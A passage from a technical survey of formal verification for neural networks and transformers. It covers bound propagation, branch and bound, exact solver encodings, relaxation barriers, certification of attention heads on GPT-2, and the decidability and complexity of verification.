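Searching for better slopes can help more in deeper networks, because the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of later neurons. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared optimised slopes with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. If the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program. But α-CROWN can improve the hidden ranges and the final bound together, and may then give a tighter bound than a linear program built on fixed ranges. It also runs well on graphics processors, unlike linear programming solvers.

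### Branch and bound

The linear pass shows that the score is at most 3. The verifier can also search for a counterexample by following the gradient of the score uphill. In the example, this search finds inputs with a score of 2, such as $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$, and nothing higher. The true maximum is therefore between 2 and 3, and whether the claim holds depends on where in that range it lies.

Branch and bound narrows the gap by dividing the problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and treats positive and negative inputs to it separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. The verifier then recomputes the bound for each case and divides any case whose bound is still too high.

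Splitting on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$ settles one side at once. If the sum is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and the score equals $h_2$, which is at most 2. If it is positive or zero, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, but $h_2$ still needs its upper line, and the bound is

$$s \;\le\; x_1 + x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; 1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3$$

This is no better than before, so the verifier splits that side again, on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. Three cases result:

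| Sign of $x_1 + x_2$ | Sign of $x_1 - x_2$ | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Either | $h_2$ | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |

The cases cover all inputs, and every bound is below 2.5, which proves the claim. The verifier did not need to split the first case on its second neuron. Skipping splits in this way is why branch and bound can finish on networks where checking every combination would be infeasible, although in the worst case the number of cases still doubles with each unstable neuron.

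Each split also adds a condition on the inputs, and plain CROWN cannot use it. Take the case where $x_1 + x_2$ is negative, and suppose a further neuron in the network received $2x_1 + x_2$. Over the full range of inputs this can reach 3. Under the condition it cannot exceed 1, because it equals $x_1$ plus a negative number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to build such conditions into the backward pass. They subtract a multiple $\beta \ge 0$ of the negative quantity, which can only raise the expression and so keeps the bound valid:

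$$2x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is $x_1$, and the bound drops from 3 to 1. The verifier tunes the $\beta$ values and the slopes together by gradient steps.

The $\beta$ terms also let the verifier rule out contradictory cases. If $x_1$ ranged only from 0.1 to 1, no input could make both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ negative, since their sum is $2x_1$. Xu and colleagues showed in *Fast and Complete* that a verifier that ignores the split conditions can fail to recognise such empty cases and then never reach an answer, even after splitting every neuron. They called a linear programming solver when necessary. With β-CROWN, the upper bound in an empty case can fall without limit as the $\beta$ values grow, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues found that their method was up to a thousand times faster on image classifiers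 than branch and bound with linear programming.

The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Li and colleagues write that it usually searches for counterexamples first, then computes linear bounds in a single pass, then runs branch and bound on up to tens of thousands of cases in parallel. For control problems with few inputs, it often divides the range of an input instead of a neuron. It chooses the input with the largest product of its coefficient in the linear bound and the width of its range. In the example, this is $x_1$, because the bound is $x_1 + 2$. Dividing its range at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three pieces with upper bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves the claim.

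Dividing input ranges works less well when there are many inputs. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues note that it fails to scale even to small colour photographs, which have 3,072 input values. An embedding ball for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small has 7,680 dimensions, so splitting neurons looks more promising there. But GPT-2's GELU neurons are curved everywhere, so splitting one tightens the approximation without making it exact.

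### Exact encodings

Older methods state the whole problem exactly and give it to a general solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent each unstable ReLU $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with an extra variable $a$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l\,(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

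With $a = 1$ the inequalities force $h = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $h = 0$. In the example the upper limits are $h_1 \le 2a_1$ and $h_1 \le x_1 + x_2 + 2(1 - a_1)$, and similarly for $h_2$. The solver finds no values that satisfy all the inequalities and also $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$, which proves the claim.

Such solvers use branch and bound internally, and they also depend on good bounds for the hidden neurons. Stable neurons need no extra variable, and tighter values of $l$ and $u$ shorten the search. On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues computed the hidden bounds once for the small set of images under test and once for all possible images. The bounds for the small set were tighter, and using them reduced the average number of cases from about 650 to 2 and the average time from 58 seconds to 3.5. Tjeng and colleagues could verify some networks with over 100,000 ReLUs because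 most of the neurons were stable.

Another exact approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with a solver for arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives each neuron two variables, its input $z$ and its output $h$, and temporarily allows them to violate $h = \max(0, z)$. The solver first finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, then corrects the violated ReLU conditions one by one.

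In the example, the solver might start with $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 1.25$. These values satisfy every linear condition, including $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$, but the ReLUs should output 0. Raising both ReLU inputs to 1.25 would repair them, but since the two inputs sum to $2x_1$, this requires $x_1 = 1.25$, which is outside the allowed range. If repeated repairs fail, the solver splits the neuron into its active and inactive cases. By splitting only when necessary, Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, for instance that they always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

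Reluplex was slow nonetheless. Zhang and colleagues report in the CROWN paper that it could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single input of a 300-neuron network. Tjeng and colleagues' method was 100 to 1,000 times faster on a comparable task. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that Marabou 2.0, a newer solver than Reluplex, replaces the one-by-one repairs with a search that reduces the total disagreement between the $z$ and $h$ variables.

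### The convex relaxation barrier

If the variable $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer problem becomes a linear program, which is far easier to solve. For each unstable neuron, the inequalities then describe a triangle, with the ReLU's graph as its two lower sides and CROWN's upper line as the third. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the whole graph, so it is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of its input $z$. In the example, the linear program still gives a bound of 3.

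Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a large family of methods, including CROWN and methods based on the dual problem, a standard reformulation of an optimisation problem. To test whether the limit matters in practice, they computed the best bounds in this family for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. These bounds were only slightly better than those of existing fast methods. The smallest input changes that produced a successful attack were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the changes that the relaxation could prove harmless. Weak attacks could have caused part of that gap, but exact solvers confirmed on some of the networks that the relaxation caused much of it.

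In the example, both ReLU inputs equal 1 at $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$, so both outputs are 1, but the triangle allows each to be as high as 1.5. It allows this because the point $(z, h) = (1, 1.5)$ is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. But $z = -2$ is only possible at $x_1 = -1$. An average of allowed inputs can have $x_1 = 1$ only if every input in it has $x_1 = 1$, and for all of those the ReLU returns $z$ unchanged. So no mixture of actual runs produces the extra 0.5. The triangle permits it because it relates $h$ only to $z$, not to the inputs that produce $z$. Adjusting slopes cannot help, since none of the lines cuts into the triangle.

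Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, therefore relax each neuron as a function of all its inputs. Applied to the example, their theorem gives, among other inequalities,

$$h_1 \le x_2 + 1, \qquad h_2 \le 1 - x_2$$

Both are easy to check, because $x_1$ is never more than 1. Adding them gives $s \le 2$, which proves the claim without splitting. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, but a fast procedure finds the one that gives the tightest bound at any given point. On image classifiers, a fast method using these inequalities verified more cases than the best relaxation with triangles. The method still treats neurons separately, so some error remains in general. The tightest convex relaxation of a whole network would be as hard to compute as the exact answer.

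Branching avoids the barrier in a different way, by removing the triangles of the neurons it splits. Cutting planes can make the results of one branch useful in others. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that tightens the relaxation without excluding any genuine counterexample. Suppose the verifier has checked only the case in which both neurons are active, where the score is $2x_1$ and at most 2. Any counterexample must then have at least one inactive neuron, so

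$$a_1 + a_2 \le 1$$

Since $h_1 \le 2a_1$ and $h_2 \le 2a_2$, the relaxed problem now gives $s \le 2(a_1 + a_2) \le 2$, so one inequality replaces the remaining two cases.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that collects such cuts automatically whenever α,β-CROWN verifies a branch. The method then tries to drop neurons that the proof of that branch did not need, because a cut with fewer neurons rules out more combinations. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which may not produce any before time runs out on large networks. The inferred cuts come from the search itself, and they increased the number of verified cases even on the large image classifiers of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks.

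## What attention and layer normalisation add to the problem

A verifier can represent a ReLU neuron exactly by splitting it into cases, but attention and layer normalisation contain operations that remain nonlinear however finely it splits their inputs. An attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product can change at once. The softmax and layer normalisation also divide by quantities that vary with the input.

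Exact encodings in linear arithmetic cannot express attention or layer normalisation. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies the effects of removing a skill from a model, uses an exact solver on a small ReLU network but has to switch to linear bound propagation for a transformer. Both methods certify the same radius on the ReLU network, but this doesn't show how tight the transformer's bounds are, because there is no exact answer to compare them with.

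### Products of two uncertain numbers

Let $x$ be one entry of a query and $y$ the matching entry of a key, with known ranges $l_x \le x \le u_x$ and $l_y \le y \le u_y$. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclose the product between two planes:

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

The upper plane exceeds the product by $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$, which is never negative, so the bound is valid. If $x$ and $y$ both range from −1 to 1, the upper plane is $x - y + 1$. It is exact at $x = y = 1$, where it gives 1, but at $x = 1, y = -1$ it gives 3, although the product is −1. No other plane has a smaller average error over the box, but the mirror-image plane $-x + y + 1$ has the same average error.

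Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter but never removes it. An attention score in GPT-2 small is the sum of 64 such products, each with its own error.

### The softmax

Shi and colleagues break the softmax into steps that they can bound separately: an exponential for each score, a sum, a reciprocal and a multiplication. Each step adds some error. The linear lower bound on each exponential must stay positive, because the sum of the exponentials goes into the denominator.

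Bounding each attention weight separately can give a loose bound on a head's output, as the head from the introductory example shows. It gave scores of 2, 0 and 1 to "Paris", "is" and "in". If the values at these positions, measured along a probe direction, are 3, 0 and 1, the head adds about 2.24 to the probe's score. If each attention score can move by up to 0.5, the weight on "Paris" can rise to 0.84 and the weight on "in" to 0.47. Using both maxima gives an upper bound of 3.0, but these weights cannot occur together because they sum to 1.31, and a head's attention weights must sum to 1.

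*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact maximum over such score ranges. If all other scores stay fixed, raising one score always moves the output towards the value at that position. The maximum therefore occurs when the scores at the highest-value positions are at the upper ends of their ranges and the rest are at the lower ends. After sorting the positions from highest to lowest value, one only has to try raising none, the first, the first two, and so on, which gives $K + 1$ candidates for $K$ positions instead of $2^K$. In the example, raising "Paris" alone gives the exact maximum, 2.65. Raising "Paris" and "in" gives 2.38, and raising none or all gives 2.24.

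Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this on small attention models that classify images. On models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20% under CROWN to 78%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound without information beyond the score ranges, such as that all scores share a query or that a token's score and value change together.

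### Division by a scale that depends on the data

A vector of sixteen entries that alternate between 1 and −1 has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the vector can change by a Euclidean length of at most 2. Such a change can bring any single entry's deviation from the mean to zero, so a verifier that bounds the sixteen squared deviations separately can only conclude that the variance is at least 0. Under that bound, only the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps layer normalisation from dividing by zero. But making all sixteen deviations zero would require a change of length 4, and with a length of at most 2, the variance never falls below 0.25.

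This effect made the bounds of Shi and colleagues much looser on a one-layer transformer that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. When one word's embedding was allowed to change, the average certified radius was only 0.019 with standard layer normalisation. It was 0.483 when they trained a version that subtracts the mean but skips the division. Accuracy barely changed (91.5% against 91.7%), so they used the modified version in their main experiments. This change is reasonable when training a model in order to verify it, but it doesn't help with an existing language model.

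*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also changes the architecture, replacing the division with a piecewise-linear operation that separates positive and negative deviations and limits the total of each. This was the best trainable replacement in its from-scratch tests, but the paper no longer recommends it for large models.

For unmodified models, Zhang and colleagues use an algebraic fact in their work on certifying attention heads. Before the learned gain and bias are applied, the $d$ entries of a normalised vector sum to zero and their squares sum to $d$ (ignoring $\epsilon$). No entry can therefore exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value, which is about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. This limit holds at every layer, so the bounds on normalised vectors cannot grow indefinitely with depth. The limit is loose, since a typical entry has an absolute value of about 1. It also does not apply to the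 intermediate values inside a block.

### Bounds for whole transformers

Shi and colleagues were the first to carry linear bounds through an entire transformer. Their method works forward through the attention layers, expressing the bounds as linear functions of the few embeddings that may change, and backward through the rest. A purely backward pass, as in CROWN, has to track how every position depends on every other one. On small models, combining the two directions cut verification time from about 140 seconds to 26, and the bounds were almost as tight as those from the purely backward pass.

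The table gives their average certified radii for one changed word in a Yelp review. The last column shows the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the model's answer, so no certified radius can exceed that distance.

| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
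| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

By this measure, the models' actual robustness hardly changes with depth, while the certified radius falls from 48% to 7% of the distance. With interval bounds, the certified radius shrinks roughly a thousandfold with every layer. Shi and colleagues left out pretrained models such as BERT because they considered these models too hard to bound tightly.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, replaced the pairs of planes with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms:

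$$x = c + g_1 \varepsilon_1 + g_2 \varepsilon_2 + \dots, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon_k \le 1$$

Two numbers that depend on the same input share noise terms, which can cancel exactly when one number is subtracted from the other. A product creates terms such as $\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2$, which the method must enclose with new noise terms. Shared terms also help to bound products. If $x$ and $y$ both equal $\varepsilon_1$, their product is a square and cannot be negative, whereas treating their ranges separately would allow −1. Bonaert and colleagues' average certified radii were 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They also certified classifiers against synonym substitutions throughout long sentences, in cases where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

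Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, return to planes and use the mirror-image plane that Shi and colleagues set aside. If $A$ and $B$ are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is the better bound at each point, and

$$\min(A, B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B)$$

This turns the choice between planes into a problem that verifiers can already handle. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line of slope $\alpha$ gives the blended plane $(1 - \alpha)A + \alpha B$, and the verifier can tune every $\alpha$ by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does. But for a product of two numbers between −1 and 1, both planes equal 1 at $x = y = 0$, so every blend also equals 1 there, although the product is 0. Tuning can find the best plane for a given property, but it cannot close this gap.

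Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Shi and colleagues on 1,400 sentiment classification tasks. The two methods differed little on one-layer models. On six-layer models, the largest gains were certified radii 1.8 times as large with a quick rule for choosing $\alpha$, and 3.6 times as large with a tuned $\alpha$. The tuned version took 33 to 97 times as long; on six-layer models for film reviews, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. In a smaller test on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, tuning improved the lower bound on the classifier's margin by only 0.5% on average, and by 1.6% when combined with a better softmax bound. Their standard models also omit the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation.

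### The worst case for one attention head

None of these methods guarantees how close its bound is to the true worst case, so when a certificate fails, the user cannot tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose. Ataei addresses this question for a single attention head.

Let $z_j$ be the normalised vector that the head reads at position $j$, and let it vary within a set $Z_j$, for example a ball around its actual value. Let $h_j = w \cdot W_O v_j$ be the value at that position along a probe direction $w$. The head then adds

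$$\varphi(z) = \sum_j a_j(z)\, h_j(z_j)$$

to the probe's score. The head certification problem is to find the largest possible contribution,

$$p^* = \max\{\varphi(z) : z_j \in Z_j \text{ for all } j\}$$

The gap of a certified upper bound $r$ is $r - p^*$. Because the residual stream is a sum, $\varphi$ is exactly this head's contribution to any score that a linear probe computes from the stream right after the block's attention step. With a different choice of $w$, the same problem bounds the head's direct effect on the difference between two next-token logits, if the scale of the final normalisation is treated as fixed.

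### A fixed query makes the problem easy

Suppose first that the query does not change, because nothing perturbs the vector at the position where the head writes its output. Each attention score then depends on one other token only. Since the weights are exponentials divided by their sum, the output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j} (h_j - \lambda) > 0$$

Every term depends on a single token, so one can maximise the terms separately and add the results. This gives the exact maximum of the sum, because the separate maxima can occur together.

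In the example, let "Lyon" replace "Paris" and "was" replace "is". Take these scores and values:

| Position | Option | Score | Value | Term for $\lambda = 2.3$ | Term for $\lambda = 2.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 2 | 3 | 5.17 | 4.43 |
| 1 | Lyon | 1 | 4 | 4.62 | 4.35 |
| 2 | is | 0 | 0 | −2.30 | −2.40 |
| 2 | was | −1 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| 3 | in | 1 | 1 | −3.53 | −3.81 |

For $\lambda = 2.3$ the largest terms at each position sum to 0.79, so some combination exceeds 2.3. For $\lambda = 2.4$ they sum to −0.26, so none reaches 2.4. Narrowing the interval between 2.3 and 2.4 leads to the exact maximum, about 2.38, for "Paris was in". Ataei shows that the same procedure is also efficient when each token varies in a box or a ball.

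If the query token also has substitutes, the calculation has to be repeated for each one. Ten tokens with eight alternatives each give 3.5 billion possible prompts, but each test of a value $\lambda$ needs only about 80 terms for each of the nine possible query tokens.

For a head in the first block of a model such as GPT-2, this covers real prompts, because the vector at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. From the second block on, each vector also contains information from earlier tokens, so the options at different positions no longer vary independently. A change early in the prompt can also alter the query at the end.

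### A varying query makes it hard

When the query varies together with a key, their score contains a term of the form $u^\top Q u'$, where $u$ and $u'$ are the two perturbations. If both lie in boxes, the largest value occurs at corners, where every entry is at one end of its range:

$$\max_{u,\, u' \in \{-1, 1\}^d} u^\top Q u'$$

This is simple if $u'$ is fixed, because each entry of $u$ should have the same sign as the matching entry of $Qu'$, but when both vectors can vary, the best sign for each entry depends on the signs of other entries. Ataei shows that an algorithm for this problem could also find the maximum cut of a graph, which is the division of its nodes into two groups with the most edges between them. Finding a maximum cut is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Head certification is therefore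 NP-hard even with only two tokens and constant values.

Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the output's total range when a score may vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2. Both theorems cover boxes and worst-case heads. A trained head may be easier, and for balls the complexity remains open once there are more keys or the values vary too. The difficulty lies in the product of query and key, since the softmax alone takes little more than sorting when the scores are in given ranges and the values are fixed.

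### What a second-order error means

For small perturbations, an attention head's output moves roughly in proportion to the perturbation radius $\rho$. A certificate's gap is the amount by which it overstates this movement. If the gap is also proportional to $\rho$, it stays roughly the same fraction of the movement however small the radius. A second-order gap is at most a constant times $\rho^2$, so halving the radius cuts this limit to a quarter and roughly halves it relative to the movement.

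Ataei constructs one certificate of each order. The faster one combines the highest value each token can reach with the worst attention weights the score ranges allow. Its error is first-order because the change that raises a token's value may lower its score. On GPT-2, the gap was about a fifth of the output's range of movement for perturbations of both 0.1% and 0.2% of a token's length.

The second-order certificate ties scores and values together. It introduces a separate variable for each product of two uncertain quantities, such as an attention weight times a token's perturbation, and arranges these variables in a matrix. For two numbers $x$ and $y$, with variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ standing for $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$, the matrix must satisfy a convex condition that includes

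$$Z^2 \le XY$$

A product can be large only if both squares are large, and the ball limits the squares. The method represents the lower side of the exponential in the softmax exactly and bounds the upper side with a straight line. Over a range of width $w$, the line's error is at most about $w^2/8$ times the exponential. This error also shrinks with the square of the radius, and it can raise the bound only at positions whose values can exceed the head's output. Ataei proves that the total gap is second-order and gives an example in which it shrinks no faster than that. On GPT-2, the gap was 0.9% of the range of movement at a radius of 0.1% and 1.9% at 0.2%.

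Solvers for such problems stop close to the optimum, so they can return a value slightly below the true maximum, which is not a valid bound. In a preliminary run, this kind of invalid bound occurred in at least 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore computes a corrected bound that is valid even if the solver stops early.

### The comparison on GPT-2

The main test used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Every normalised vector that a head reads could move within a ball, and the probe direction was the direction of the head's output. The table shows median gaps as a percentage of the output's range of movement, for heads that attend to five tokens. Ataei measured the gaps against the exact worst case when the query was fixed, and against the worst input that a search found when the query varied.

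| Query | Radius (share of token length) | CROWN | α-CROWN | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5 | 19.9 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| Varying | 1% | 217 | 172 | 9.8 |

The new certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a varying query and a radius of 1%, CROWN's median error was more than twice the whole movement it was meant to bound. Interval bounds were off by 6 to 19 times the movement. Linear bounds took a fraction of a second to compute, while the new certificate took a median of 10 to 22 seconds.

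The accuracy guarantee is informative only for very small perturbations, up to about 0.4% of the length of a token's vector, because GPT-2's attention scores are very sensitive to changes in the vectors. Across 6,480 cases with radii of up to 2%, only two had a token that provably received the most attention throughout the perturbation ball.

Longer contexts also require more computation. The median time rose to 382 seconds for heads that attend to 13 tokens. At GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, the matrix would have nearly 200,000 rows. Ataei describes a sparser version that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

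### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Linear bound propagation bounds each operation separately and then adds the results. In the vector of sixteen entries, a change of length 2 adds at most $4/16 = 0.25$ to the variance through the squares of the changes. Considered alone, each squared deviation can grow by up to 3.75, which happens when almost the whole change goes into that one entry. Adding the sixteen maxima and dividing by sixteen gives 3.75 instead of 0.25, because the calculation counts the same change sixteen times. For a vector with $d$ entries in a ball, it overestimates the increase by a factor of $d - 1$, or 767 in GPT-2 small. In a box, all entries can change by their maximum at once, and the same calculation overestimates by a factor of only about 4.

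Choosing better slopes doesn't help, because any straight line that lies above $x^2$ at both −1 and 1 is at least 1 at $x = 0$, where $x^2$ is 0. Ataei proves that every method that bounds operations one at a time adds up separate maxima in this way on the curved part of a computation. Up to 500 rounds of slope optimisation left α-CROWN's median disadvantage on GPT-2 heads practically unchanged, which is consistent with this result.

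He also measured the loss across a whole GPT-2 block, including layer normalisation and the MLP. He perturbed one token at the block's input, subtracted the linear part of the effect, and measured how much the rest could influence a head in the next block. In 132 cases, the sum of separate maxima was a median of 140 times the true maximum. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times that sum.

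The conic certificate does not fix this problem, because it covers a single head and not the composition of many layers. It assumes that the set of normalised vectors the head reads is already known. For a probe after the sixth block of GPT-2 small, 72 heads and six MLPs contribute to the stream, and the inputs of the later ones depend on the outputs of the earlier ones. Adding the certificates of the twelve heads in one block gives a valid bound, but this again sums worst cases that may not occur together. Ataei names certification through depth as the first direction for further work.

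## Soundness, completeness and the answer "unknown"

When a sound but incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the user can't tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose. Consider again the toy network with the score $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. CROWN's upper bound on $s$ is 3, although the true maximum is 2. Now take a second network with a single hidden neuron:

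$$t = 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \;\le\; 0.75\,(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5 \;\le\; 3$$

CROWN's bound is again 3, but here it is exact because $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ gives $t = 3$. The output stays below 2.5 for the first network but not for the second, even though the bound is the same for both.

A search for counterexamples would quickly find one in the second network. In a large network, however, a failed search is weak evidence that none exist. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition contains counterexamples that its designers planted where the usual gradient search has trouble finding them.

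Loose bounds cause many "unknown" answers in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe an intentionally simple competition entry that searches for counterexamples, runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which adds branching and cutting planes, proved 1,982. The simple tool therefore missed more than 1,400 provable properties, though it also ran without a graphics processor. For transformers, Liu and colleagues attribute frequent false alarms to the approximation errors of existing verifiers.

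Complete verifiers also run out of time. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. For one of the networks, 14% of the properties timed out.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi traced where the slack comes from in tiny attention models. Once they had solved the softmax step exactly, most of the remaining gap came from loose bounds on the value vectors and, in some cases, from the relaxation of the layers after the attention step. This diagnosis requires a known exact answer, which is not available for any model large enough to be of practical interest.

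### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues showed, when they introduced Reluplex, that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

A competition benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks shows why. Take the clause "A or not B or C" and represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1. When all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the neuron

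$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - (1 - B) - C) = \mathrm{ReLU}(B - A - C)$$

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the output $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of such neurons, one for each clause. Then $y_1$ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second output, $y_2$, can add up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ over all inputs. Each term is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between, so requiring $y_2 \le 0$ excludes intermediate values. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast solver for all such formulas.

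Smooth functions raise a different problem, because the verifier has to reason about exponentials of real numbers. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that verification is decidable for networks with sigmoid and tanh neurons if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real arithmetic with exponentials. Whether such an algorithm exists was an open problem when the paper appeared. *Verisig* (2018) shows that the question is decidable for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. It also becomes decidable if the user accepts a small tolerance $\delta$ on every condition.

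If texts can be of any length, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a given transformer encoder accepts any text. In an encoder, unlike a decoder, each position can attend to the whole text. If "accepts" means that a probe fires, they are asking whether the probe ever fires.

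Whether an encoder accepts at least one text has been proved undecidable for an idealised class of encoders. Attention in these models uses the hardmax function, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions, and the positional embeddings contain numbers that grow without limit. The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles must form a triangle with rows of one, two, three and more tiles, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a complete triangle exists. But an encoder can read a text as a list of tiles, use attention heads to find each tile's neighbours, and accept only valid triangles. An algorithm that decided whether such an encoder accepts at least one text would therefore solve the puzzle.

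*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is also undecidable for softmax transformers, even those with only two attention layers and no information about token positions. Such a model can measure how often each token occurs and test polynomial conditions on the counts. For instance, it could accept a text only if the counts of three tokens satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, as 3, 4 and 5 do. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, so none can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one text.

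Verification is at least as difficult for open-ended generation. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. Deciding whether a probe ever fires while such a model writes without a length limit is therefore as hard, in general, as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given line.

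The question becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, because one can then try every text. It also becomes decidable if the model uses a fixed number of bits for each number. Such a model can distinguish only finitely many situations, so one can cut pieces out of a very long text without changing the result. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this to show that if an encoder with repeating positional embeddings accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. The problem is therefore in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. With arbitrary positional embeddings, the problem is at least as hard as any in that class.

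Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Such a transformer can implement a counter that runs up to $2^{2^N}$ although its own size grows only polynomially with $N$, so the shortest text it accepts may be extremely long. Deciding whether it accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that the worst case takes doubly exponential time. The hardness result holds even if positions can attend only to earlier text, as in a language model. They leave the case of softmax attention open.

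| Network | Length of input | Arithmetic | Deciding whether a violation exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed | Exact | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh network | Fixed | Exact | Equivalent to a problem that was open in 2023 |
| Hardmax encoder, or softmax transformer with two attention layers | Unlimited | Exact, or precision that grows with length | Undecidable |
| Any computable transformer | At most $n$ tokens | Any | Decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete for expressive classes, depending on how $n$ is written |
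| Encoder with repeating positional embeddings | Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | In NEXPTIME |
| Masked transformer that attends to one position | Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |

### Which assumptions a deployed model meets

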